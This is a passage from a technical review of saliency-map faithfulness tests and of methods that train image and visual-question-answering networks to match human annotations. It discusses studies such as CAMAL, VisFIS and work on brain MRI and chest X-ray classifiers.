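None of these tests can check an explanation against the features the network really uses, because nobody knows what those are. Zhou and colleagues make this check possible by altering the data so that a network must use known features to be accurate.

A network could ignore a watermark planted on every image of one class and go on using the original content. In experiments on an earlier dataset of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds, a network could be accurate from the animal alone, the background alone or both. The test therefore first makes the original content less predictive by reassigning labels at random. If each label in a two-class task keeps its value with probability 0.5, nothing in the original image predicts the new label, and a classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most 50%. If the probability is 0.8, the limit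 is 80%. The test then adds a watermark only to images with the new positive label. A network that reaches 95% accuracy is almost certainly using the watermark, because the chance of scoring that high by luck is negligible on a reasonably large test set.

The final step is to compute the map and measure what share of its total lies where the cue can appear. When the original content carries no information, the share should be close to 100%, even on images without the watermark, because the network can use its absence as evidence for the negative class. The test must therefore count every place where a cue could appear. If positive images carry a watermark at the top edge and negative images carry one at the bottom, a network may recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. A test that counts only the bottom edge would then reject a correct map.

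Researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, adding watermarks, blur, noise, or changes in brightness or hue to the images. About 70% of the networks passed 95% accuracy. Of five saliency methods, SHAP, which scores features by their average contribution across many combinations, did best. On average, 69% of its total score fell in the altered area, which covered 40% of the image. With watermarks, the share was 82% in an area covering 31% of the image. With blur, it was only 47% in an area covering 36%, not far above the result for a map with random scores. LIME averaged 49% overall.

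Attention weights did worse in a parallel experiment on beer reviews. The researchers reassigned the labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. By contrast, models that select a few words and pass only those to a classifier identified the articles almost perfectly in most runs. In a harder version, where half of the articles carried no information, these models sometimes selected uninformative ones.

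Planted cues give the test a known correct answer, but Zhou and colleagues concede that they are artificial and that the failures may be milder on natural data. The test also rates a method on networks trained with scrambled labels, so a good result doesn't show that its map of a network in clinical use is faithful. The test is mostly useful for exposing unfaithful methods, and the failures it found are hard to dismiss because the maps often missed much of the cues even though they were obvious.

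### Formal limits on attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines how much attribution scores can reveal in principle. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its average output on a reference set. A linear method scores each feature separately when the model is a sum of separate functions of its features. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one.

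Suppose someone uses such a score to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. The sensitivity of the decision is the chance of saying yes when the model does respond, and the specificity is the chance of saying no when it doesn't, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1.

A feature's score can correctly give the effect of setting that feature to its reference value without showing the effect of a small change. In a simple example, two models each have one feature, the brightness of a corner marker, which is 0.9 in the input and 0 (black) in the reference. Model A's output rises from 0 to 0.5 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays level. Model B's output stays at 0 until brightness reaches 0.8, then climbs steeply, passing 0.5 at 0.9. A complete method must give the marker a score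 of 0.5 in both models, because turning it black lowers each output by 0.5. But a small change in brightness around 0.9 has no effect on model A's output and a large effect on model B's.

The theorem assumes that the reference lies outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models is rich enough, a condition that neural networks of moderate size meet. It is a worst-case result, so ordinary training might still produce better-behaved networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. However, the image experiments treated single pixels as features, while a clinician reads a map by regions. The theorem doesn't cover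 Grad-CAM, because its scores need not add up to the difference in output, but this isn't evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful.

They propose testing the model directly. To find out whether it responds to ten pixels where a watermark appears, a tester changes those pixels many times and records the output. Under an assumption about how steeply the output can change, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a response of more than 1% to a 5% change with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This test doesn't require a map, but someone must already suspect the watermark. Zhou and colleagues point out that for most real datasets nobody can anticipate every artefact, and finding the unexpected ones is a major reason people want maps.

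Direct tests are more practical for steered models because the features to test are already named. Researchers can perturb the foreground and background separately, delete a descriptor or overwrite a concept score.

### Interpreting a good score

A map passes these tests if it faithfully shows what the model relies on, even if that is a shortcut. In the invented scan, the probabilities could still be 0.90, 0.30 and 0.85 if the highlighted region were the corner marker. This is a practical concern with the brain tumour dataset that Akter and colleagues used, because earlier work showed that tumour type can be predicted from information other than the tumour, including the anatomy in the slice and how the slice was chosen.

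For pituitary tumours, the ordinarily trained network had a deletion area of only 0.07 and an IROF score of 0.91, both very good, while the brightest point of its map fell inside the tumour on just 7% of images. The map may have highlighted real evidence outside the tumour. But the insertion area was a poor 0.43, and the network may simply stop predicting "pituitary" as soon as an image is damaged. Meningioma, another of the three tumour types, had the opposite pattern, with an insertion area of 0.96 and a deletion area of 0.69, as would happen if the network tended to classify damaged images as meningioma. Deleting regions in random order would help to distinguish these explanations.

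Scores from steered and unsteered networks are also hard to compare because both the network and the map have changed, so a better score might not be due to the map. Akter and colleagues compared their ordinary network with one trained to give consistent maps when the image is flipped or cropped. The insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion area worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and IROF stayed at 0.57. The two changes are no larger than the variation between the five splits of the patients, and the researchers decline to call the result a gain in faithfulness.

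A change in the network's confidence alone can distort the comparison. In the invented example, removing the region lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, a drop of about 3 in the logit. If steering makes the network more confident, so that it starts at 0.999, the same drop in the logit lowers the probability only to about 0.98. Comprehensiveness then shrinks from 0.60 to 0.02, even though removing the region affects the logit as much as before.

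Networks also differ in how well they tolerate grey patches. In another invented comparison, the map is the same for both.

| Network | Full image | Highlighted region removed | Random region removed | Comprehensiveness | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Steered | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Steering improved comprehensiveness but reduced the gain over random removal, because removing any region disrupts the steered network's predictions. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* makes the insertion and deletion scores part of the training objective, so training can improve them by changing how the network responds to altered images as well as by changing the explanation map.

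A partial remedy is to score both maps on both networks, using the same replacement and a random control. The two scores on a given network differ only in the map used, so any gap between them comes from the map. If the steered network's map scores no higher on the steered network than the unsteered network's map does, a higher score after steering reflects a change in the network.

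## Training saliency maps to match human annotations

One way to steer a network is to treat its saliency map as a second output and train that output to match an annotation. Later versions of this idea build on *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, which penalised a network for large gradients in parts of the input that people had marked as irrelevant. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) argues that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them to match domain knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. Because this argument assumes that explanations are faithful and stay faithful while training constrains them, it can't show that steering makes them faithful.

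### One training step

The objective adds a second term to ordinary training:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × explanation loss.

The task loss measures errors in the prediction, the explanation loss measures the mismatch between map and annotation, and *λ* sets how much the mismatch counts.

One training step can be worked out by hand for a small invented network. The network takes two inputs from a scan, *l* for the lesion and *m* for a corner marker, and computes the logit *z* = *al* + *bm*. Both inputs are 1, the patient has the disease, and the weights are currently *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. The logit is therefore 4, the probability of disease is 98.2%, and the task loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) is only 0.018. The saliency map is the gradient of the logit with respect to each input, which is 1 for the lesion and 3 for the marker. The annotation covers only the lesion, so the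 explanation loss is the square of the marker's gradient, or 9. With *λ* = 0.1, this adds 0.9 to the total loss.

The software then calculates how the total loss changes with each weight. For *b*, the explanation loss contributes a slope of 0.6 and the task loss a slope of −0.018. With a learning rate of 0.5, *b* falls from 3 to about 2.71, while *a* rises slightly to 1.009. Over many steps, the network moves weight from the marker to the lesion, as intended.

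This calculation needs second derivatives because the map is already a derivative, of the logit with respect to the input, and the training step depends on how that derivative changes with each weight. Here that is trivial to work out because the marker's gradient is *b* itself. In a deep network, the gradient at one pixel depends on many weights, so the software has to record the backward pass that produced the map and differentiate through it too, which takes extra memory and time.

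Some studies avoid part of the computation. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, kept the full calculation for a convolutional network. For three transformers, it treated the weights that Grad-CAM gives to the feature maps as constants. The explanation loss can then directly change only the layers that produce the feature maps, not the layers that turn those maps into a prediction.

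In the two-number network, the gradient describes the whole behaviour, so penalising it must change the behaviour. In a deep network, the penalty may leave the behaviour unchanged. If the output has levelled off at the marker's current brightness, as in model A of the previous section, the penalty is zero even though erasing the marker would change the answer.

Most of the recent studies train Grad-CAM maps instead of input gradients. In a network that averages its last feature maps over the grid and passes the averages to a linear classifier, as ResNets do, the cells of the Grad-CAM map add up to the logit apart from a constant (before negative values are set to zero). Training such a map to fall inside the mask therefore changes which cells contribute to the logit, but the cells inside the mask may still contain information about the marker.

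### What each loss rewards

The losses differ mainly in the map they treat as perfect. As before, *hᵢ* is the map's value at cell *i*, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *mᵢ* marks the mask. The penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*, in the general form used by *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, is Σ(1 − *mᵢ*)*hᵢ*². It ignores everything inside the mask. An alignment loss takes the average distance |*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*|, so the ideal map is uniformly bright inside the mask and dark outside. The energy loss is simply the negative of the share of brightness inside the mask. In *CAMAL*, Hundal and colleagues use

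*β* − *α*,

where *α* is the map's mean value inside the mask and *β* is its mean value outside.

Three invented maps on a 100-cell grid, with a mask covering ten cells, show how much the choice matters. Lower is better in every column except the share inside the mask.

| Map | Penalty outside the mask | Mean distance from the mask | Share inside | *β* − *α* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell inside the mask at full brightness | 0 | 0.09 | 100% | −0.1 |
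| The whole mask at full brightness | 0 | 0 | 100% | −1.0 |
| The same, with a glow of 0.1 everywhere else | 0.9 | 0.09 | 53% | −0.9 |

The outside penalty does not distinguish between the first two maps. Hundal and colleagues' loss is much lower for the third map than for the first, although nearly half of the third map's brightness lies outside the mask.

Hundal and colleagues count this as a strength. They shifted, shrank and enlarged real masks to imitate increasingly bad maps, then checked whether each loss rose with the damage. Their own loss tracked the damage almost perfectly. A loss that only suppresses brightness outside the mask didn't respond to shrinking at all, and its rank correlation with the size of a shift was only about 0.5. This shows that their loss measures distance from a mask well, which is useful if a network ought to use the whole object. They acknowledge that researchers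 disagree about whether it should, and side with those who think so.

Faruqui and Dubey take the opposite view for X-rays. Their annotations are boxes that include healthy tissue around the abnormality, and they argue that a loss that rewards covering the whole box would teach the network to use that tissue as evidence. They therefore penalise only the share of strong saliency that falls outside the box. Both positions seem reasonable for their annotations, because a box around a small nodule contains mostly lung, whereas the outline of a cat excludes the background.

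The choice of loss also affects which agreement score improves. On two sets of everyday photographs, *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* found that the energy loss gave the best share of brightness inside the boxes, while the distance loss gave the best intersection over union. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50% barely affected networks trained with the energy loss but clearly hurt those trained with the distance loss. Boxes on only 25 images, 1% of one training set, raised the share by as much as 23 percentage points and lowered F1, a measure of classification performance, by 0.3 points. Overall, though, the study found a trade-off between agreement and F1. The background also helps to identify objects in ordinary test photographs, so a network that stops using it loses useful evidence.

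### CAMAL

Hundal and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T and EfficientNet-B0), two transformers (ViT-B/16 and SwinV2-T) and a hybrid of the two types (MaxViT-T). The datasets were breast ultrasound scans labelled normal, benign or malignant, photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and photographs of 102 kinds of flowers. For each combination of network and dataset, they used tenfold cross-validation, training the network ten times on different parts of the data and testing it each time on the rest. They weighted the explanation loss and the task loss equally (*λ* = 1).

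Grad-CAM normally needs a separate backward pass for each image. Hundal and colleagues add up the correct-class logits of all images in a batch and run one backward pass on the sum. Each image gets the same gradients as it would from its own pass, because its feature maps don't affect the other images' logits. Training still took up to 73% longer than ordinary training, though at most 5% longer for ResNet-18. Steering adds no computation after training.

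They compared their networks with two baselines, one with no steering and one steered, as in earlier work, towards regions picked out by CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For the CLIP baseline, they ran Grad-CAM on CLIP's image encoder and used the result in place of a human mask. The table gives the range of intersection-over-union scores across the six networks, in percent.

| Dataset | Steered with masks | Unsteered | Steered with CLIP regions |
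|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 33.8–44.0 | 2.0–14.4 | 1.8–2.8 |
| Cats and dogs | 67.1–80.2 | 3.7–10.8 | 2.5–5.1 |
| Flowers | 69.4–80.8 | 1.8–9.7 | 5.3–12.5 |

The gains are very large and statistically significant for every network and dataset, but part of the gap comes from how the score is calculated. Hundal and colleagues count a pixel as highlighted only if its value exceeds 0.7. A map that peaks on a dog's face and fades over its body might cover a tenth of the dog at that threshold, and it would score at most 10% even if it highlighted none of the background. Their loss trains maps to fill the outline, which also raises this score. The low scores of the unsteered networks therefore don't establish that those networks attended to the wrong part of the image.

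Hundal and colleagues measured faithfulness with removal (deletion) and insertion curves, using zero as the replacement value. In the headline comparison, with networks steered by CLIP regions, their networks had a 39% smaller area under the removal curve and a 35.3% larger area under the insertion curve, both improvements. The appendix has the more relevant comparison, with unsteered networks, where the removal area was 13.6% smaller and the insertion area 6.4% larger.

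The two sets of figures together imply that CLIP steering made the maps worse. If the mask-steered networks scored about the same in both comparisons, the CLIP-steered networks had a removal area roughly 40% larger than the unsteered ones and an insertion area about 20% smaller. Their maps also overlapped the masks less than the unsteered maps did in ten of the twelve combinations involving ultrasound or pets. Hundal and colleagues noticed in a pilot study that CLIP's regions were often fragmented or off the object. The 39% therefore measures the advantage of good annotations over bad ones, while the 13.6% is closer to the effect of steering itself.

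The sample for these curves is also narrower than the number of networks suggests. Each fold contributed one test image per class, so there were 3 ultrasound scans for every 37 pets and 102 flowers. Because the published curves pool all the datasets, they show little about breast lesions.

The mask-steered networks also had higher average accuracy than the unsteered ones in 16 of 18 combinations, with the largest gains on ultrasound. The CLIP baseline makes it doubtful that these gains came from learning to use the lesion. On ultrasound, ViT-B/16 averaged 70.3% without steering and 82.3% with masks, but in the other comparison it reached 82.6% with CLIP regions, although its maps had an overlap score of 1.8%. Across all the combinations, masks gave higher accuracy than CLIP regions only half the time. Perhaps any extra constraint on the map helps a large network trained on few scans, whether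 or not it directs the map to the lesion.

Hundal and colleagues also steered agents that learn to play simple scenarios from the game *Doom*. The steered agents' maps matched the outlines of relevant objects better than those of unsteered agents. Their average score was also higher, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Hundal and colleagues didn't run the removal and insertion tests on the agents.

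### The brain MRI study

Akter and colleagues got a less favourable result with a loss that never sees the tumour masks. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour and added a penalty for inconsistent maps. If someone flips or crops a scan, the map of the altered scan should match the original map after the same flip or crop. It should also differ from the maps of other scans in the batch. For scan *i*, the penalty is

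−log [exp(*sᵢᵢ*/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sᵢⱼ*/*τ*)],

where *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity between the transformed map of scan *i* and the map computed from the altered version of scan *j*, and *τ* is a constant, here 0.5. Suppose a batch holds two scans. If a map has a similarity of 0.9 with its own counterpart and 0.3 with the other scan's map, the penalty is 0.26. If both similarities are 0.9, it rises to 0.69. A network therefore can't satisfy the loss by producing the same central blob for every scan.

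Agreement improved even without masks. The brightest point fell inside the tumour on 36.02% of scans, up from 27.24%, and the share of saliency inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Akter and colleagues don't claim to know why. One plausible reason is that maps which have to follow the image and differ between patients tend to highlight structures that vary between patients, such as tumours.

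The faithfulness tests gave conflicting results. Overall, insertion improved, deletion worsened and the score for removing whole regions stayed the same. The pattern also differed between tumour types. For meningioma, the deletion area improved from 0.69 to 0.41 and region removal from 0.44 to 0.53, while insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90. For glioma, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92, but region removal fell from 0.42 to 0.39.

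Overall, the insertion and deletion areas both grew by 0.05, so the gap between them stayed at 0.37. Both areas would grow like this, with no improvement in the map, if the steered network merely assigned higher probabilities to damaged images. Akter and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits the unchanged region-removal score, and it would mean that faithfulness stayed about the same on average. The explanation is an inference from rounded averages.

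The study is small, as its authors acknowledge. They used one dataset, one network design and one random seed, so the five patient splits show how results vary between patients but not between training runs. The dataset also has the known bias described earlier. Some of the random crops kept as little as 8% of the scan, which could remove the tumour entirely. The authors did not measure whether the maps became more consistent under flips and crops, which is what the loss was meant to achieve. The study shows that agreement can rise without a clear rise in faithfulness. Nobody trained on tumour masks, so it can't show that doing so would have the same result.

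### Two chest X-ray studies

Faruqui and Dubey trained on radiologists' annotations in *Learning from the Right Regions*, which covers 14 abnormalities in 15,000 chest X-rays. One X-ray may show both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, so they compute a separate saliency map for each abnormality and compare it only with the boxes for that abnormality. They average the penalties within each abnormality before averaging across abnormalities, so that the common ones don't dominate.

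The strongest steering, which gives the two losses equal weight, raised the share of saliency inside the right boxes from 0.140 without steering to 0.625 for EfficientNet-B1, from 0.052 to 0.551 for ViT-B/16, from 0.060 to 0.403 for ViT-B/32 and from 0.095 to 0.570 for Swin-B. Steering at a tenth of that weight produced most of the gain. For ViT-B/32, it did slightly better than the strongest steering, at 0.422.

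Classification performance changed much less than agreement with the annotations. Micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all abnormalities, rose from 0.690 to 0.692 for EfficientNet-B1 and from 0.617 to 0.654 for ViT-B/16, but fell from 0.632 to 0.618 for ViT-B/32. Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration once, so differences of this size could be due to chance, but the gains in agreement are too large and consistent to be explained that way.

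In the transformers, the explanation loss couldn't directly adjust the layers after the feature maps, but agreement still rose by between 0.34 and 0.50. A map can therefore change substantially while the final stage of the network, which turns features into a diagnosis, trains only on the labels. The diagnosis may still have come to depend more on the boxed regions, since the features feeding that stage did change. Faruqui and Dubey didn't test for this reliance, and they state that their results don't by themselves establish causal faithfulness.

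Their earlier paper, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), uses "faithfulness" more loosely. It reports gains in "spatial faithfulness", but every explanation score in it measures overlap with boxes, and it has no deletion, insertion or other intervention test either. It compares losses across 224 DenseNet-121 models for seven chest abnormalities, with different ways of computing the Grad-CAM map and four strengths of steering. Median accuracy barely depended on the strength, although the average fell slightly and results became more variable. Maps computed from the squared difference between the disease and no-disease logits matched the boxes most consistently, while maps computed from the disease logit alone did poorly.

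In that paper, the explanation loss is one minus the share of the most salient pixels that lie inside the boxes, so giving the loss more weight should raise that share. Instead, the share fell as the weight increased from 0.25 to 1, as did the proportion of boxes that the maps touched at all, while the share of total saliency inside the boxes rose. This may be because the code did not follow the printed formula, which reduces the map to zeros and ones before comparing it with the boxes and so leaves no useful gradient to train on. If the code used the graded values instead, the training target was closer to the share of total saliency.

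### Why the findings on faithfulness differ

Hundal and colleagues report that agreement with human annotations and faithfulness improved together, while Akter and colleagues found that only agreement improved. The results conflict less when both studies use unsteered networks as the baseline, since insertion then improved by 6.4% in one and by about 7% in the other, calculated from rounded figures. The results still differ on deletion, with the area under the curve falling by 13.6% in one study and growing by about 14% in the other. No experiment has isolated the cause, so the explanations below are inferences.

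The data may account for much of it. In a photograph of a cat, the best clues to the breed are mostly on the cat itself. If a network already uses the animal, steering a patchy map to cover the animal makes the map more faithful. In the brain scans, useful evidence also lies outside the tumour, so moving the map onto the tumour could take it away from something the network still uses. The effect of steering on faithfulness would then depend on whether the annotation covers what the network relies on, which is usually what researchers want to find out.

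The losses also differ in strength and aim. Hundal and colleagues train directly on outlines and get maps that fill them. The consistency loss leaves 82% of the saliency outside the tumour, so the faithfulness tests had less change to detect.

Setting pixels to zero adds another uncertainty. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much the choice of replacement can matter, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When the researchers replaced patches with an extreme dark value, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.347 and a random ordering had 0.355, with overlapping confidence intervals. When they instead blocked the same patches inside the network's attention layers, the areas were 0.336 and 0.512. Grad-CAM therefore looked barely better than random under the first procedure but clearly better under the second. Zero is a milder value than theirs (it is black in a raw image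 and average brightness in one that has been centred on the mean), so the damage in Hundal and colleagues' test may have been smaller, but they report no random ordering for comparison.

Either the order of the pixels or the location of the networks' evidence must have changed, because neither greater fragility nor higher overall confidence can explain the whole result. A network that is more sensitive to missing pixels should lose confidence faster during removal and recover it more slowly during insertion, but the steered networks recovered faster. Higher overall confidence would have enlarged the removal area.

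The shape of the maps alone could make confidence fall faster in the removal test. When a map fills the animal's outline, removing the highest-ranked pixels first takes out the whole animal early, whereas a map with several separate peaks leaves large parts of it visible for longer. Dembinsky and colleagues suspect that in one of their own experiments steering changed the explanation more than it changed the network's behaviour. A simple control for *CAMAL* would be to rank the pixels by the human mask and run the removal test on the unsteered network. If its confidence fell as fast as the steered network's, steering would have improved the map without much change in what the network uses.

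## Whether steering the map changes what the model relies on

In *CAMAL*, steering networks towards CLIP's often misplaced regions raised accuracy about as often as steering them towards human masks. A gain in accuracy after steering is therefore weak evidence that a network has started to use the annotated features. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) had already reached that conclusion in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* with a simpler control, in which they replaced the human annotations with random numbers.

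### Random annotations as a control

The task was visual question answering, in which a network receives a photograph and a question such as "Is this food sweet?" Networks for this task often guess from the question alone. If the answer to most yes-or-no questions in the training data is "no", a network can do well by answering "no" without using the image. The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this because its test set has a different distribution of answers, in which "yes" is more common.

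Two steering methods, HINT and SCR, had produced large gains on this dataset. HINT penalises a network when its gradients rank the regions of an image differently from a human attention map. SCR requires only a set of important regions, and it penalises a network when its correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods on the human annotations and then on wrong ones. In one version, they subtracted each human score from 1, so the least relevant regions became the most important. In another, they drew the scores at random. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

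| Annotations | HINT, all questions | SCR, all questions | SCR, yes/no | SCR, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| Human, reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |

Wrong annotations worked as well as right ones overall, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Drawing new random scores in every pass through the data made no difference either.

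The control rules out human guidance about where to look as the reason the networks became more accurate. Shrestha and colleagues argue that steering disrupted training enough to weaken the networks' learned bias towards common answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR. On VQAv2, a related dataset whose answers have the same distribution in training and testing, steering lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues also tried a penalty that uses no image annotations and pushes every answer's score towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2.

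The results do differ by question type, though. Nearly all the gain came from yes-or-no questions, where a model improves a great deal once it stops relying on "no" being common. On the "other" questions, which have many possible answers, human annotations scored 2.9 points higher than random ones with SCR, but only 0.6 points higher with HINT. The human annotations may have helped SCR on these questions, but the random ones offset this by doing better on yes-or-no questions.

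The control also doesn't show whether the human annotations changed what the networks relied on, because accuracy doesn't measure that. The annotations barely changed the maps. The rank correlation between HINT's gradients and the human scores was 0.01 without steering, 0.10 with human annotations and 0.05 with random ones. In 70% of HINT's correct answers, the region that most affected the answer was not among the three that people considered most relevant. These experiments therefore show that weak steering can produce large gains in accuracy for the wrong reason, but not what strong steering would do.

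### VisFIS: training on the relevant part of the input

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied with a method that passes the random-annotation control. It steers the map, but it also trains the network on altered inputs. The networks in their experiments receive an image as a set of vectors, one for each object that a detector has found, and every object has a human relevance score. Let *x*ₑ be the input after replacing the irrelevant objects with vectors of −1, and let *x*ᵤ be the input after replacing the relevant ones instead. If *f*(*x*) is the network's distribution over answers and *y* is the correct answer, then

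sufficiency loss = −log *f*(*x*ₑ)*ᵧ*

uncertainty loss = KL(uniform, *f*(*x*ᵤ)).

The sufficiency loss is small when the network answers correctly from the relevant objects alone. This loss keeps what people marked, unlike the faithfulness score of the same name, which keeps what a map highlights. The uncertainty loss uses the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when the network spreads its probability evenly over all answers after losing the relevant objects. Two further losses act on the map: the invariance loss penalises importance outside the annotation, and the alignment loss rewards similarity between the map and the human scores.

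In the two-number network from the previous section, altered inputs change how strongly training adjusts each weight. On the full scan, the task loss pushes the lesion's weight *a* (currently 1) up with a slope of only 0.018. Removing the marker lowers the logit to 1 and the probability of disease to 73.1%, which raises the slope to 0.269, about 15 times as much. The network has to learn the lesion because no other evidence is left. This input doesn't change the marker's weight *b* (currently 3), because the marker is absent. The uncertainty loss lowers *b* by using an input where only the marker is visible. The probability of disease for that input is 95.3% and the target is 50%, so the loss pushes *b* down with a slope of 0.45.

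Ying and colleagues tested the method on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with exact object masks, and on two datasets of ordinary photographs, GQA and VQA-HAT. To create shifted data, they grouped the questions by their first few words and split each group 80/20. The table gives accuracy in percent on the shifted data. "Random masking" means training with a new random selection of objects removed from the input each time.

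| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random masking | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS, human annotations | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

The best gain over training without human annotations is 4.7 points, on CLEVR-XAI. With LXMERT, a larger pretrained network, the gain on that dataset was only 1.1 points. HINT and SCR didn't beat random masking on CLEVR-XAI, which fits the earlier doubts about them. The size of the main gain also depends on how the questions were split. VisFIS beat the unsteered network by 7.0 points on the split in the table, but by 2.4 to 3.4 points on three other random splits of the same dataset, reported in the appendix to *VisFIS*.

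Random annotations hurt VisFIS, so its gains do depend on what people marked. But they are a harsh comparison because they stay fixed throughout training, so the sufficiency loss may repeatedly train the network to answer a question correctly while the object it is about is hidden. Random masking is a fairer comparison for that loss. With human annotations, the sufficiency loss alone reached 40.9%, 4.1 points above the unsteered network. Random masking gained 2.3 points over the same network without any annotations.

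The appendix also reports accuracy on the shifted data when one loss gets random annotations and the other three keep the human ones. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when the sufficiency loss got random annotations, to 39.6% for the alignment loss and to 41.9% for the uncertainty loss. For the invariance loss, which penalizes importance outside the annotation, it was 44.2%, slightly higher than with human annotations. That penalty therefore added nothing that depended on the annotation's content, much as in the experiments with HINT and SCR. The alignment loss also acts only on the map, but its effect did depend on the content, and when used alone it produced the largest gain of the four, 4.8 points over no steering. Evidently, training a map can change what a network does in some settings.

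With the uncertainty loss alone, accuracy on inputs that contained only the relevant objects fell from 48.8% to 10.8%. The network may have learned to give uncertain predictions whenever parts of the input were missing, which satisfies the loss without distinguishing relevant parts from irrelevant ones. Adding the sufficiency loss rules out this solution because it trains the network to answer confidently when the irrelevant parts are missing.

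### When agreement goes with accuracy

If steering helped by bringing the evidence a network uses closer to the evidence people use, networks that agree more with people should be more accurate. Across their CLEVR-XAI networks, Ying and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between average agreement and accuracy, with a margin of error of 0.19. The full VisFIS method had the highest accuracy but a lower rank correlation with the human scores than the unsteered network (0.23 compared with 0.29).

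Ying and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they sorted about four million individual predictions by how faithful their explanations were, as measured by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Among the most faithful explanations, answers were correct about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed best with the human scores and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed worst. Among the least faithful, agreement had essentially no relationship with accuracy. This makes sense if a faithful map shows what the network used, because using the wrong object usually produces the wrong answer, while an unfaithful map can highlight any part of the image. The percentages come from curves fitted to the data, and they note that the pattern need not be causal. For example, an easy question could lead to both a good map and a correct answer.

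The finding makes agreement more useful as a check on single predictions than as a score for a whole network, provided someone has first tested the explanations. It doesn't show that steering makes explanations faithful. In the appendix to *VisFIS*, the average sufficiency score improved from 0.35 without steering to about 0 with VisFIS, but comprehensiveness worsened from 0.48 to 0.30. Random masking alone brought sufficiency to −0.05, so much of the improvement probably came from training on incomplete inputs, since a network that has often seen missing objects remains confident when a test removes them.

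The most surprising result is that measuring what a network relies on did not help predict its accuracy on shifted data. Researchers would like to make such predictions before they have any shifted data. Ying and colleagues used ordinary test data to measure reliance in three ways: accuracy from the relevant objects alone, confidence from the irrelevant objects alone, and stability when irrelevant objects change. They fitted a formula to 90 networks, used it to predict the accuracy of 10 others on shifted data, and repeated this for 10,000 random divisions. Ordinary accuracy alone had an average correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the three reliance measures lowered the correlation to 0.852.

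Ying and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend these measures as predictors of performance under shift, though they still consider the properties desirable. The measures may have failed because the shift changed which answers went with which kinds of question, not which objects were relevant. A network could use the right objects and still rely on memorized common answers. Reliance on the lesion might better predict performance when the shift affects a marker in the image, but their experiments didn't test this.

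### Chest X-rays with the shortcut reversed

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, did study shifts of that kind. For one task, detecting an enlarged heart, they combined X-rays from two sources. 90% of the sick patients came from the first source in the training data, and 90% came from the second in the test data. The networks could therefore learn to recognise the source, a shortcut that would mislead them in the test. For the other task, detecting pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the researchers reversed it in the same way.

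They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a network that depends heavily on a reversed shortcut scores lower. They measured agreement with intersection over union, highlighting as many pixels as the mask contained to avoid an arbitrary threshold. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with agreement computed from input gradients.

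| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Agreement | Pneumonia: AUC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked inputs | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
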